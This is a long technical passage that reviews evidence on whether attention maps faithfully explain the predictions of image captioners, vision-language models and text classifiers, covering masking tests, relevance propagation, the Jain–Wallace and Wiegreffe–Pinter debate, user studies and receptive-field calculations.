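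The captioner was based on Google's Show and Tell, which has no attention, so Burns and colleagues had to find the evidence by other means, including occlusion. They divided the photograph into a 10 by 10 grid, blanked out one square at a time and recorded how far the probability of the correct gender word fell. The square with the largest effect lay on the person in 42.8% of photographs, compared with 21.3% for a randomly chosen point. In most photographs the most influential square was therefore somewhere else, but the network may still have used the person, since the test counts only the top square and a network could use both the person and the snowboard.

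Burns and colleagues then trained a captioner on extra copies of the photographs with the people masked out, penalizing any difference between the probabilities of "man" and "woman" on those copies. A second penalty encouraged confident choices when the person was visible. Gender errors fell from 12.8% to 7.0%. When they masked the people in the test photographs, this captioner still produced about two male words for every female one, compared with 3.45 or more for captioners trained without the first penalty.

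An attention captioner could make the same mistake even if its weights for "man" were concentrated on a snowboarder, so the test would also be to mask the person.

### Tracing a word back to its inputs

Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Explain and Improve*, compared attention maps with several other methods on captioners that had attention. One captioner used Lu and colleagues' sentinel, and the other had eight attention heads. The main alternative was layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a word's score among everything that contributed to it:

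1. Start at the output with the score of the chosen word. This is the total relevance to distribute.
2. Divide it among the inputs to the last layer in proportion to what each one added. If input *i* added *z*ᵢ to a total of *z*, it receives the share *z*ᵢ/*z* of the relevance.
3. Repeat the division layer by layer until the relevance reaches the pixels and the preceding words.

In the earlier invented example, the previous word, hidden state and context vector added 0.5, 3.0 and 1.0 to the score for "surfboard", and these amounts are also their relevance. The next step divides the context vector's 1.0 among the grid cells by multiplying each cell's weight by what its vector adds to the score before weighting. If one cell has a weight of 0.8 and its vector adds 0.5, while another has a weight of 0.2 and its vector adds 3, their relevance is 0.4 and 0.6, so the cell with the smaller weight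 matters more. Relevance can also be negative, when a region lowers the word's score.

Relevance propagation treats the attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't account for what made the network attend to a region. Sun and colleagues therefore tested all the maps by changing the input. They divided each photograph into patches of 8 by 8 pixels, covered the 20 highest-ranked patches in each map, and checked whether the captioner still produced the same object word. Across 9,645 object words, covering the patches chosen by relevance propagation made the word disappear more often than covering those chosen by attention. Two gradient-based methods that also produce fine-grained maps did better than attention.

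The small patches put attention at a disadvantage. Twenty of them cover less than 3% of a 224 by 224 image, about the area of five cells in the attention grid. A fine-grained map can place them on the most informative details of a hydrant, whereas an attention map will tend to cluster them in one area. The patches chosen with the other maps were more influential, but some of that advantage came from the maps' finer resolution.

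An attention map over an image has no weights for the preceding words, though in "A red fire hydrant sitting in the grass in a field", for example, the earlier words might make "field" more likely. Relevance propagation does assign relevance to the preceding words, and Sun and colleagues checked those values by deleting the three most relevant words while leaving the photograph unchanged. This lowered the probability of the next word more often, and by more on average, than deleting random words, which shows that the text influenced the output.

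They also tested whether a map could be used to detect a hallucinated object word. They took 1,742 common object words from captions of Flickr30k photographs, 715 of them hallucinated, and reduced each word's map to a single number, such as its maximum or average. They reported the results as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct word gets a higher number than a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so guessing gives 0.5. The attention statistics scored between 0.51 and 0.56. The best relevance statistic and the sentinel measure, 1 − β, both scored 0.60. All of these scores are weak, since even at 0.60 the hallucinated word would get the higher number in about 40% of pairs.

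Attention weights over the image are poorly suited to this task because they add up to 1 whether or not the object is there. The sentinel lets the total weight on the image vary, which may be why it did slightly better. The task is also difficult because hallucinated words have more than one cause. In several of Sun and colleagues' examples, most of the relevance in the image was negative, which suggests the word came from the text. But when a captioner called a yellow frisbee a banana, the relevance on the frisbee was positive. The network had used the right object and misidentified it, so a map for "banana" would look much like a map for a correct word.

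### Sharp attention and wrong answers

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found no detectable correlation between how compact a model's attention was and whether its answer was correct, although people often trust a map more when its bright area is small and compact. The study measured how widely attention was spread and how many separate clusters it formed in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which have 3 to 7 billion parameters. Across 3,090 questions, the correlations of these two measures with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001.

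They also masked the 30% of image patches with the most attention, and accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. This is compatible with the correlation result, because the correlation compares one question with another, while masking compares the same questions with and without part of the image. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and its attention is equally sharp, on average, for the right and wrong answers. Sharpness then doesn't help predict which 70 are right. If masking the attended patches reduces the number to 60, the model still needed those patches for at least ten of its correct answers.

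In one example, PaliGemma's attention was tightly concentrated when the model wrongly answered no to the question "Is the dog wearing a collar?" *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports cases similar to those in *Seeing but Not Believing*, in which attention falls on the right region but the text gives that region the wrong attribute.

Attention patterns did contain some information about correctness. A classifier trained on attention features from all 32 of LLaVA's layers reached an AUC of 0.725, but one trained on a single layer's hidden state reached 0.956 on questions about whether an object was present. A person looking at a heat map would be unlikely to see the patterns the attention classifier used. Mann and colleagues averaged the weights over all attention heads, which may have hidden useful patterns in individual heads, and they note that larger models might behave differently. They also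 measured how sharp the attention was, not whether it fell on the right object.

### Comparing the attended region with other regions

Masking 30% of an image could lower accuracy even if the patches were chosen at random, so the drops that Mann and colleagues found are hard to interpret on their own. *AnswerMap* (2026) reports a test with a random comparison, using Qwen3-VL-4B and questions that the model had answered correctly. For each kind of map, the researchers turned the top 8 of 64 squares grey and counted how often the answer changed. TextVQA questions are about writing in an image, and GQA questions are about objects and how they relate.

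| How the squares were chosen | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap*'s own method | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Covering one square at a time | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Attention combined with gradients | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| At random | 8.2% | 4.5% |

On TextVQA, attention was more than twice as good as chance at finding squares that mattered, which gives some support to the influence claim. On GQA, it was no better than chance. The best-performing method cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip separately, and asks whether the strip contains what the question is about. A square gets a high value if the model confidently answers yes for both its row and its column. *AnswerMap* attributes attention's poor performance partly to attention sinks, which are positions that receive attention weight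 regardless of the question.

The "best layer" here is the one that did best on a separate object-location test, so another layer might have been better at finding squares that change the answer. The last layer scored about the same, though, at 18.3% and 4.2%. Redundancy is a more general problem for masking tests. If an image shows the same word on two signs, covering the attended sign may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used that sign.

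For captions, the closest modern equivalent of Sun and colleagues' experiment comes from Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*. They deleted the top-ranked pixels from COCO photographs and measured how likely Qwen2.5-VL-3B still was to produce its original caption, on a scale from 0 for a blank image to 100 for the full one. Deleting the top 30% of pixels gave a score of 73.5 when they were ranked by raw attention, 52.9 with a version of relevance propagation, and 50.3 with their own method. Their method multiplies each attention weight by what the attended vector directly adds to the score of the next word, then sums the results over heads and layers. The much higher score for raw attention suggests that the weights alone leave out much of what determines the caption.

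### An audit of medical models

Doctors may see a heat map as evidence that a model has examined the right part of an X-ray. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested this assumption on several vision-language models that answer questions about chest X-rays. They covered the patches of an image one at a time, measured how much covering each patch changed the model's preference for its answer, and compared the results with the attention map. The correlation ranged from −0.168 to −0.050 for three versions of MedGemma and was −0.117 for Qwen3-VL-8B, so patches with more attention tended to affect the model's preference slightly less. If attention tracked influence, the correlation would be clearly positive.

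LLaVA-RAD's map had a positive correlation of 0.137 with the effect of covering patches, but covering them hardly affected the model, and it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Correlations between maps can therefore be positive even when the image as a whole has almost no effect on the answer.

The negative correlations do not show that the models systematically attend to the wrong places. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. Integrated gradients, a method that doesn't use attention weights, also correlated negatively with the occlusion results on the first set. Attention and integrated gradients may both be unfaithful here, but covering single patches may also miss evidence spread over a larger area. MedGemma's occlusion maps did contain some relevant signal, since they placed more of their total inside radiologists'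 boxes than attention did (for the base version, 0.148 compared with 0.087).

Sadanandan and Behzadan checked their location tests by applying them to two ordinary X-ray classifiers. The classifiers' gradient-based maps matched the radiologists' markings clearly better than shuffled maps did, so the tests can detect a good map. This result does not show that a good map would have correlated well with single-patch occlusion.

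### Attention from selected heads

The results are much more favorable to attention when researchers train it to find relevant regions or select particular heads. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a component trained to find relevant parts of an image. On V* Bench, a set of questions about small visual details, masking the regions this component attended to lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. The model clearly depended on the attended regions, but this result applies to a component trained to find them, not to attention in general.

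*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) identifies a small set of heads that link a phrase to the object it refers to. In its examples, masking the top 20 removed most of the attention to that object, and the model drew its box in the wrong place. These are illustrations, but *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) gives figures for a related experiment. The researchers copied the queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, from one run of a model into another. Copying them for 32 heads made the model answer about the region from the first run in 74.0% of cases. Copying them for 32 random heads from the same layers never had this effect.

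That is strong evidence that these heads can determine which region the model describes. Yet when the researchers blocked the same heads from attending to the image, the model still gave its original answer in 88.2% of cases, presumably because other heads supplied the information. So even a map from heads known to influence the answer may show only one of several ways the model gets information from the image.

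## If different attention weights give the same prediction, is the map an explanation?

Masking a word or an image region changes the input, so the network computes new attention weights. Researchers can also keep the input fixed and change the weights directly. If very different weights give the same prediction, the original map cannot show that the highlighted words were necessary for that prediction. The map can still accurately record the weights the model used, and much of the 2019 dispute over attention was about whether such a record counts as an explanation.

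In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined a classifier that gave a film review a score of 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The attention map highlighted the word "waste", but they found a different set of weights that emphasized "was" and gave the same score. They argued that highlighting either word was misleading, since the two could not both be chiefly responsible.

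### What a faithful map should do

Jain and Wallace assumed that if attention weights faithfully explain predictions, words with high weights should also rank highly on other measures of importance, and different weights should give a different prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the alternative map is as good an explanation as the original. Most of the later dispute concerned the second assumption.

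Jain and Wallace tested both on ten datasets, including film reviews, news articles, hospital records, question answering and SNLI. Their main models used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text once forwards and once backwards, so the hidden state at each word can draw on the words on both sides. For SNLI, the model computed one row of weights over the premise, using a single vector for the hypothesis. It resembled the simpler model of Rocktäschel and colleagues but was less accurate, labelling about 78% of test pairs correctly. Jain and Wallace did not test word-by-word grids or models that generate text, such as captioners and translators.

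### Agreement with other measures of importance

The first comparison was with gradient importance, which Jain and Wallace calculated with the attention weights held fixed at the values shown on the map. The other comparison was with leaving words out. They deleted one word at a time and measured the change in the output probabilities with the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |*y*ᵢ − *y*′ᵢ|, summed over the labels *i*

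If deleting a word changes the probabilities of the three SNLI labels from 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the total variation distance between the two predictions is half the sum of the absolute changes, or (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.10.

Each method ranks the words of the premise, and Jain and Wallace compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. This is the number of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A 14-word premise has 91 pairs, so if the rankings agree on 64 and disagree on 27, τ is (64 − 27)/91, or about 0.4. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

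The averages for SNLI were as follows.

| Predicted label | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and gradients, no recurrence | Attention and leaving words out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Contradiction | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Entailment | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The encoder without recurrence computes each word's vector from that word alone. With this encoder, attention agreed better with gradients on every dataset. Jain and Wallace had expected this because an LSTM's hidden states mix information from many words. But the improvement on SNLI, between 0.13 and 0.18, was the smallest in the study.

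The LSTM's correlations are modest, though well above chance on average, and they vary widely between sentence pairs, with standard deviations of about 0.2. On most datasets, gradients and leaving words out agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either, which strengthened Jain and Wallace's case. On SNLI, the one exception, these two reference measures agreed with each other no better than attention agreed with leaving words out. If a weak match with leaving words out counts against attention on SNLI, it counts at least as much against gradients.

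The exception also weakens one of their answers to a technical objection. A premise contains many words such as "a" and "of" whose relative ranking hardly matters, but Kendall's τ counts those pairs like any others. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that this noise could lower their figures, but replied that it should lower the agreement between gradients and leaving words out just as much, and it had not. That reply doesn't work for SNLI. They could still point to the higher correlations in models without recurrence, which noise alone does not explain.

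Neely and colleagues reject the comparison altogether, as Chaszczewicz (2023) describes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* They argue that agreement between measures is a valid test only if one of them is already close to ideal. They found little correlation among a range of importance measures, so low agreement may reflect problems with the reference measure as much as with attention.

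### Shuffled and altered weights

Jain and Wallace tested their second assumption by randomly shuffling the attention weights among the words in a text, leaving the hidden states unchanged. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was 0.006 for the film review. In many texts one word had a very high weight, yet shuffling barely changed the prediction, perhaps partly because an LSTM spreads information across neighboring hidden states. The clearest exception was a model that detected diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When it predicted diabetes, shuffling changed the output considerably. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those records are such strong evidence that the output drops when they get too little attention.

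They then searched for the most extreme alternative. For each text, a program looked for new weights **α**′ that were as far as possible from the original weights **α** while keeping the output almost the same:

maximize JSD(**α**′, **α**) subject to TVD(*y*′, *y*) ≤ ε

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two sets of weights are. It is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when they put their weight on entirely different words. The allowed change in output, ε, was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. The search often found weights close to the maximum distance from the original, even for texts where the original map had one dominant word.

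Jain and Wallace give no overall number for SNLI on either of these tests, but print one example. The premise describes a man standing outside an ice cream shop holding his bike, and the hypothesis is "a man is running on foot". The program's new weights changed the output by only 0.002.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that each premise word adds a fixed amount to the score for contradiction, multiplied by its weight. (The numbers are invented.)

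| Word | Amount before weighting | Original weight | Altered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| standing | 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| bike | 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| man | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Score** | | **2.5** | **2.5** |

The bright square moves from "standing" to "bike", and the score stays at 2.5. Both words are good evidence that the man isn't running, so the model can reach the same label by emphasizing either. The second map shows that other weights can give the same score, but "standing" still had an effect under the original weights, where it supplied 2.1 of the 2.5 points.

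Jain and Wallace anticipated some of this. They noted that a text may have several good explanations, though they thought a model should then highlight all of them. They conceded that the attention step might be very unlikely to produce the altered weights. They did not treat gradients or the effect of leaving words out as true measures of a word's importance, and they said it was subjective how strongly attention should correlate with them. Their firmest conclusions concern recurrent models.

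### Erasing the highest-weighted items

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) uses an easier test. It sets aside the original words and tests only whether the weights correctly rank, by importance, the vectors that enter the attention step. The models classified questions by topic or reviews by rating, with five or ten possible labels. Some models attended to single words, and others attended to whole sentences in their final layer.

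To erase an item, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1 again. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, erasing the first item leaves 0.75 and 0.25. In the vast majority of texts, erasing the highest-weighted item changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random one, and most of the exceptions were near-ties. This supports the influence claim, at least for the inputs to the attention step.

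However, the effect was seldom large enough to change the label. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, neither erasure changed the label in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. In 8% to 12%, erasing the highest-weighted item changed it but the other erasure did not. Redundancy probably explains part of why the label seldom changed, since a question about sports may mention sports in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

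Serrano and Smith therefore also erased items one after another, from the highest weight downwards, until the label changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ranking the items by attention weight often did better than a random order, but ranking them by gradient did better still. For every model with an encoder, the texts in which the gradient order changed the label sooner outnumbered those in which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. For some recurrent models, a large share of several hundred words had to be erased before the label changed. A list that long would be unreadable as an explanation even if every word on it were necessary. Models without an encoder needed far fewer erasures, and for them attention ranked the items about as well as gradients or better.

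Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance, not a fail-safe one. Later summaries can make the finding sound harsher. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes cases in which removing low-attention words caused "catastrophic failures", but when Serrano and Smith compared single items, the highest-weighted one nearly always mattered more than the other. They tested only text classification and used no entailment data.

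### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to what Jain and Wallace concluded from the altered weights.

One objection was that attention weights cannot vary independently of the model that computes them. Training adjusts the attention step together with the encoder and output layer, so each depends on the others. Jain and Wallace detached the weights and chose new ones separately for each text. They did not show that any single trained model would produce all of those weights, so the altered maps were not equally plausible explanations.

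The other objection was that a map can be *an* explanation without being the only one. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that film reviews in one dataset average 179 words, so the model combines 179 weights into a single score, and many combinations give the same result. SNLI premises are shorter, but the same reasoning applies. A 14-word premise has 14 weights that must add up to 1, so 13 of them can vary freely, while only two of the three label probabilities can. There will nearly always be other weights that give exactly the same prediction, although they need not be very different from the originals.

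This makes Jain and Wallace's result less surprising, but it also supports part of their case. If other weights that give the same prediction almost always exist, a map alone can almost never show that the prediction required the weights it displays.

### Four tests of attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed four tests. The first was to check whether a model needs attention weights at all. They retrained each classifier with the same weight on every word and compared F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and run from 0 to 1.

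| Task | Learned attention | Even weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Attention made almost no difference on the last two tasks, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped them, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST as a borderline case. Testing whether a model needs attention is a sensible check before interpreting any map, and it takes only one extra round of training.

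They next trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention maps vary without deliberate alteration. On SST the maps stayed similar. For patients without diabetes they differed a great deal, so it is less impressive that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights for those patients. This variation is still a problem for anyone who wants to interpret the maps, because a hospital that retrained the same model could get a different map for the same patient.

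In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights contain useful information about the words. They took the weights from the trained LSTM and imposed them on a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbors. They then compared the network's results with those it produced using equal weights, weights it learned itself, and weights from an adversarial model described below.

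| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better on all four tasks with the LSTM's weights than with even weights or its own, so the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary. The test shows that they pick out words useful for the task, but it is weaker evidence that the LSTM itself relied on those words, because a different network made the predictions. The LSTM had also read the whole text before computing its weights, so they may carry information about context that the simple network could not get itself.

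The fourth test answered the objection that no real model produces the altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete adversarial model to imitate the original model's predictions while giving different attention weights. For each text, training minimized

TVD(*y*ₐ, *y*) − λ KL(**α**ₐ ‖ **α**)

where the subscript *a* marks the adversarial model. The first term brings the predictions together. KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and subtracting it pushes the maps apart. A larger λ gives more importance to the maps and less to the predictions.

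On all four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversarial models whose F1 scores were within 0.01 of the original model's, even though their attention weights differed by an average of 0.41 to 0.51, where the maximum is 0.69. These differences were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found by searching for new weights for each text separately. In a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the adversarial model spread it over several. Still, Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that the existence of such models should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful interpretation from attention.

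They also argued that adversarial weights are worse explanations, because the simple network usually performed poorly when guided by them. On SST and IMDb, it did worse with them than with equal weights. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the adversarial weights came from models trained with a larger λ than the ones that had closely matched the original F1 scores. For diabetes, the F1 score of the model that supplied the weights had itself fallen to 0.690. Weights from models trained with a smaller λ might have done better.

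Even an adversarial model that matched every prediction with different attention weights would not prove the original map wrong, because two models can reach the same predictions differently. It would show only that a model's predictions do not determine its attention map. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that developers can also train models whose attention maps mislead people about what the predictions rely on.

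### What remains open for entailment

Wiegreffe and Pinter used only datasets where each example had a single text and there were two possible labels. They left entailment and question answering to future work, so their reply does not show how an SNLI model would do on any of the four tests. Their results may not carry over to entailment, which compares two texts.

The check with even weights would be especially useful for SNLI, where the one-row attention model of Rocktäschel and colleagues gained little over their best model without attention. If even weights worked as well as learned ones, there would be no point in interpreting the map by Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard.

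Another approach is to build a model in which a weight of zero means that the model did not use that pair of words. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) did this for an SNLI model that has no LSTM and links words across the two sentences. Its weights could be exactly zero, unlike softmax weights. Overall, 8.5% of the weights were above zero, which is about 10 of the 112 cells for a typical sentence pair. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.5%. Such a map reliably shows which links the model did not use, but it still doesn't show how much each remaining link affected the label.

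### Different meanings of "explanation"

The two sides often used "explanation" in different senses, and the evidence supports different conclusions for each.

If an explanation has to identify what was necessary for the prediction, Jain and Wallace are right that an attention map is not an explanation. Their altered weights give the same prediction, which is enough to show that the original weights were not necessary, whether or not a real model would produce the altered ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models show the same thing under stricter conditions.

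If an explanation is a record of part of the computation, an attention map is still an explanation when different weights would give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter call this kind of access partial transparency. The record is narrow, however, because it leaves out what each hidden state contained. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) also defends attention as *an* explanation, in a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case. It supports the claim with a separate experiment that connects the weights to the decision by removing the sentences with the highest weights and checking whether the predictions change.

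Most people who look at a map probably want to know which words mattered most, which is the influence claim. Getting the same prediction from altered weights is weak evidence against that claim, as the example with "standing" and "bike" showed. The erasure and correlation tests are more relevant, and they suggest that attention in recurrent classifiers ranks inputs better than chance but often worse than gradients do. For SNLI, the case against attention is weaker than the title *Attention is not Explanation* suggests, because attention matched the effect of leaving words out at least as well as gradients did.

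Finally, an explanation may only need to be plausible. None of the tests so far measured this, as they involved no human judges.

### Whether people find the maps helpful

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested several kinds of explanation on 180 people with no background in computer vision. Participants saw the predictions of a network that identifies birds, with or without explanations, and then judged when it would be right or wrong. They did no better with heat maps than with the predictions alone. They did better with explanations based on concepts such as stripes, or on what would have to change for the network to give a different answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1, and that of the alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4.

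Despite the title, this experiment did not test attention weights. It used VGG-16, which has no attention step, and five heat-map methods that estimated the importance of image regions in other ways, such as from gradients. The results suggest that people may find it hard to predict a network's behavior from a highlighted image. Attention maps could well have the same problem, but the results are not direct evidence of that.

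In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by study type, such as randomized trial or systematic review, with help from a language model that was highly accurate at the task. The display showed the model's probability for its answer and, in some conditions, highlighted words in the abstract according to their real attention weights. On average, the experts rated the probability above 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, while the highlighted words mostly scored around 2.

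The rating also depended on how the weights were displayed. For systematic reviews, it averaged 2.58 with a colored background and 1.75 with bars beneath the words, although people can generally compare lengths more precisely than shades. The experts reported the least frustration when there were no highlights, perhaps because they were used to plain text. Five people are too few to settle much, but the study shows that attention maps can fail even to be plausible. It doesn't show whether the highlighted words influenced the model.

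### Tests on larger language models

More recently, Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, also changed attention weights in transformers, by adding a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax. They had reason to think such words help a model retain earlier context, since inserting commas at clause boundaries had reduced the damage to its predictions. The change raised attention to these words by 16% to 24% but produced no net gain in any of the four small models tested. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones, and LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, though that result comes from only two runs.

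Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behavior rather than controlling it. Their experiment is too limited to show this in general. In OPT-1.3B, the average weight rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and they confirmed the increase only for words five positions back. The lack of improvement also doesn't show that attention has no influence. If the original weights were already about right, changing them could easily leave performance the same or make it worse, as happened in two of the models.

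A more constructive approach starts from the fact that the heads do different things. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used attention weights to predict what would happen if part of a text were removed. A plain average over all heads was unreliable for this. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the length of a football player's shortest field goal, the average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word, although one head had put high weights on all three of the player's distances. Their method gives each head its own coefficient θ:

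score of a passage = Σ θ × (attention to the passage), summed over all heads

Suppose one head gives passages A and B weights of 0.6 and 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Averaging the two heads scores B higher, at 0.45 to A's 0.35. If experiments show that removing A changes the answer and removing B does not, the method can learn a large θ for the first head and a small one for the second, so that A gets the higher score.

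Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from 2,000 examples. For each example, they removed random parts of the text 32 times and recorded how the probability of the model's response changed. On new texts, the learned scores predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that repeat many such experiments for every text, and better than gradients did. This is good evidence that attention weights contain information about influence, but it applies to the learned combination, not to a single head or a plain average.

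*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar method to regions of an image, using a separate attention feature for each head. The method learns only from cases where the model's final answer was correct, so it may be less reliable when the answer is wrong.

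## Does a weight on a grid cell or word refer only to that cell or word?

An attention weight multiplies a vector that usually carries information from parts of the input beyond the cell or word it is mapped to. A bright patch over a surfboard marks a vector computed from the surfboard, the man standing on it and some of the sea. The map can therefore mislead people about which parts of the input the network used, even when the weight had a large effect on the output.

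### How much of the photograph one grid cell covers

The receptive field of a grid cell, the area that can affect its vector, is much larger than the cell's own 16 by 16 block on the map, and Xu and colleagues noted that these fields are "highly overlapping". The size of the field follows from the design of VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers in five blocks, with pooling after each block. (The other three of its 19 layers classify the image, and the captioner doesn't use them.)

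The step is the distance in pixels between neighboring positions in the current grid. A 3 by 3 convolution takes in one more position on each side, so it widens the field by two steps. Pooling merges two adjacent positions in each direction, which widens the field by one step and then doubles the step. The field starts as a single pixel, the first block's two convolutions widen it to 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels, and pooling widens it to 6.

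| Block | Convolutions | Step (pixels) | Field after convolutions | Field after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 116 | 124 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 252 | not used |

The captioner takes its vectors from the end of the fifth block, before the last pooling. Each cell's receptive field is 252 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel photograph. The fields of the four cells in the middle of the grid cover the entire photograph. Much of a corner cell's field lies beyond the edge, but it still covers a square of 134 by 134 pixels, about 36% of the photograph. The fields of neighboring cells are offset by only 16 pixels, so they are nearly the same.

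### Why the center of the field counts most

In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how strongly a position's value responds to a small change in each pixel in its field. The response is greatest at the center and falls off quickly towards the edges. This matters because the map would give almost no information about location if every pixel in the field mattered equally.

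This happens because a central pixel can reach the output by more routes through the layers than a corner pixel can. In one dimension, with four convolutional layers and kernels three positions wide, nine inputs can reach a given output, and the numbers of routes from them are 1, 4, 10, 16, 19, 16, 10, 4 and 1. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 19 × 19 = 361 routes and each corner pixel has one. With more layers, the pattern approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve.

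Luo and colleagues call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses the same term for the full area. The full field grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the effective field grows only with the square root of that number, so it takes up a smaller share of the full field as layers are added. In a network that labels street scenes, the full field was 505 pixels wide, while the effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and 150 after.

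They didn't measure VGG-19, but their theory allows a rough estimate. Each 3 by 3 convolution adds ⅔ × step² to the variance of the bell curve if all kernel weights are equal, and each pooling layer adds ¼ × step² if it averages its inputs. The variance summed over the layers in the table is about 924, which gives a standard deviation of about 30 pixels. Along each axis, roughly 95% of the influence would come from a band about 120 pixels wide, half the width of the full field. About 4% of the total influence would come from the cell's own 16 by 16 block.

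The true figures will differ because trained kernels don't have equal weights and VGG-19 pools by taking the largest value, not the average. But the estimate suggests that a cell's vector mostly describes its neighborhood, including a good deal outside the cell's square on the map. A bright patch at the top left points to something near the top left, but it can't show whether the useful information came from a clock or from the hand holding it.

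This also affects the tests that compare maps with objects. Attention weight just outside a bounding box may still bring in information about the object, so the attention correctness scores of Liu and colleagues probably understate how much of the context vector concerned the object named. The Gaussian blur that Xu and colleagues added to their pictures has about the right shape, though Luo and colleagues remark that their paper had assumed a Gaussian without justifying it.

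### Hidden states carry information from other words

In text, a weight on one word can also refer to earlier words, because each hidden state of an LSTM builds on the previous one. As a drastic simplification, suppose each state is half the new word and half the previous state. After "not a good film", the state at "film" is 50% "film", 25% "good", 12.5% "a" and about 6% "not". An attention weight of 0.8 on "film" brings 0.2 of "good" into the context vector, while a weight of 0.1 on "good" itself brings in only 0.05. The map would show a bright "film" and a dark "good", although most of the information about "good" arrived through "film".

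An LSTM's gates can keep information about a word such as "not" for many steps or discard it at once, and the attention map doesn't show which happened. The premise LSTM of Rocktäschel and colleagues ran in one direction only, so its last state could contain information about the whole premise. A high weight on the last word of the premise may therefore have little to do with that word.

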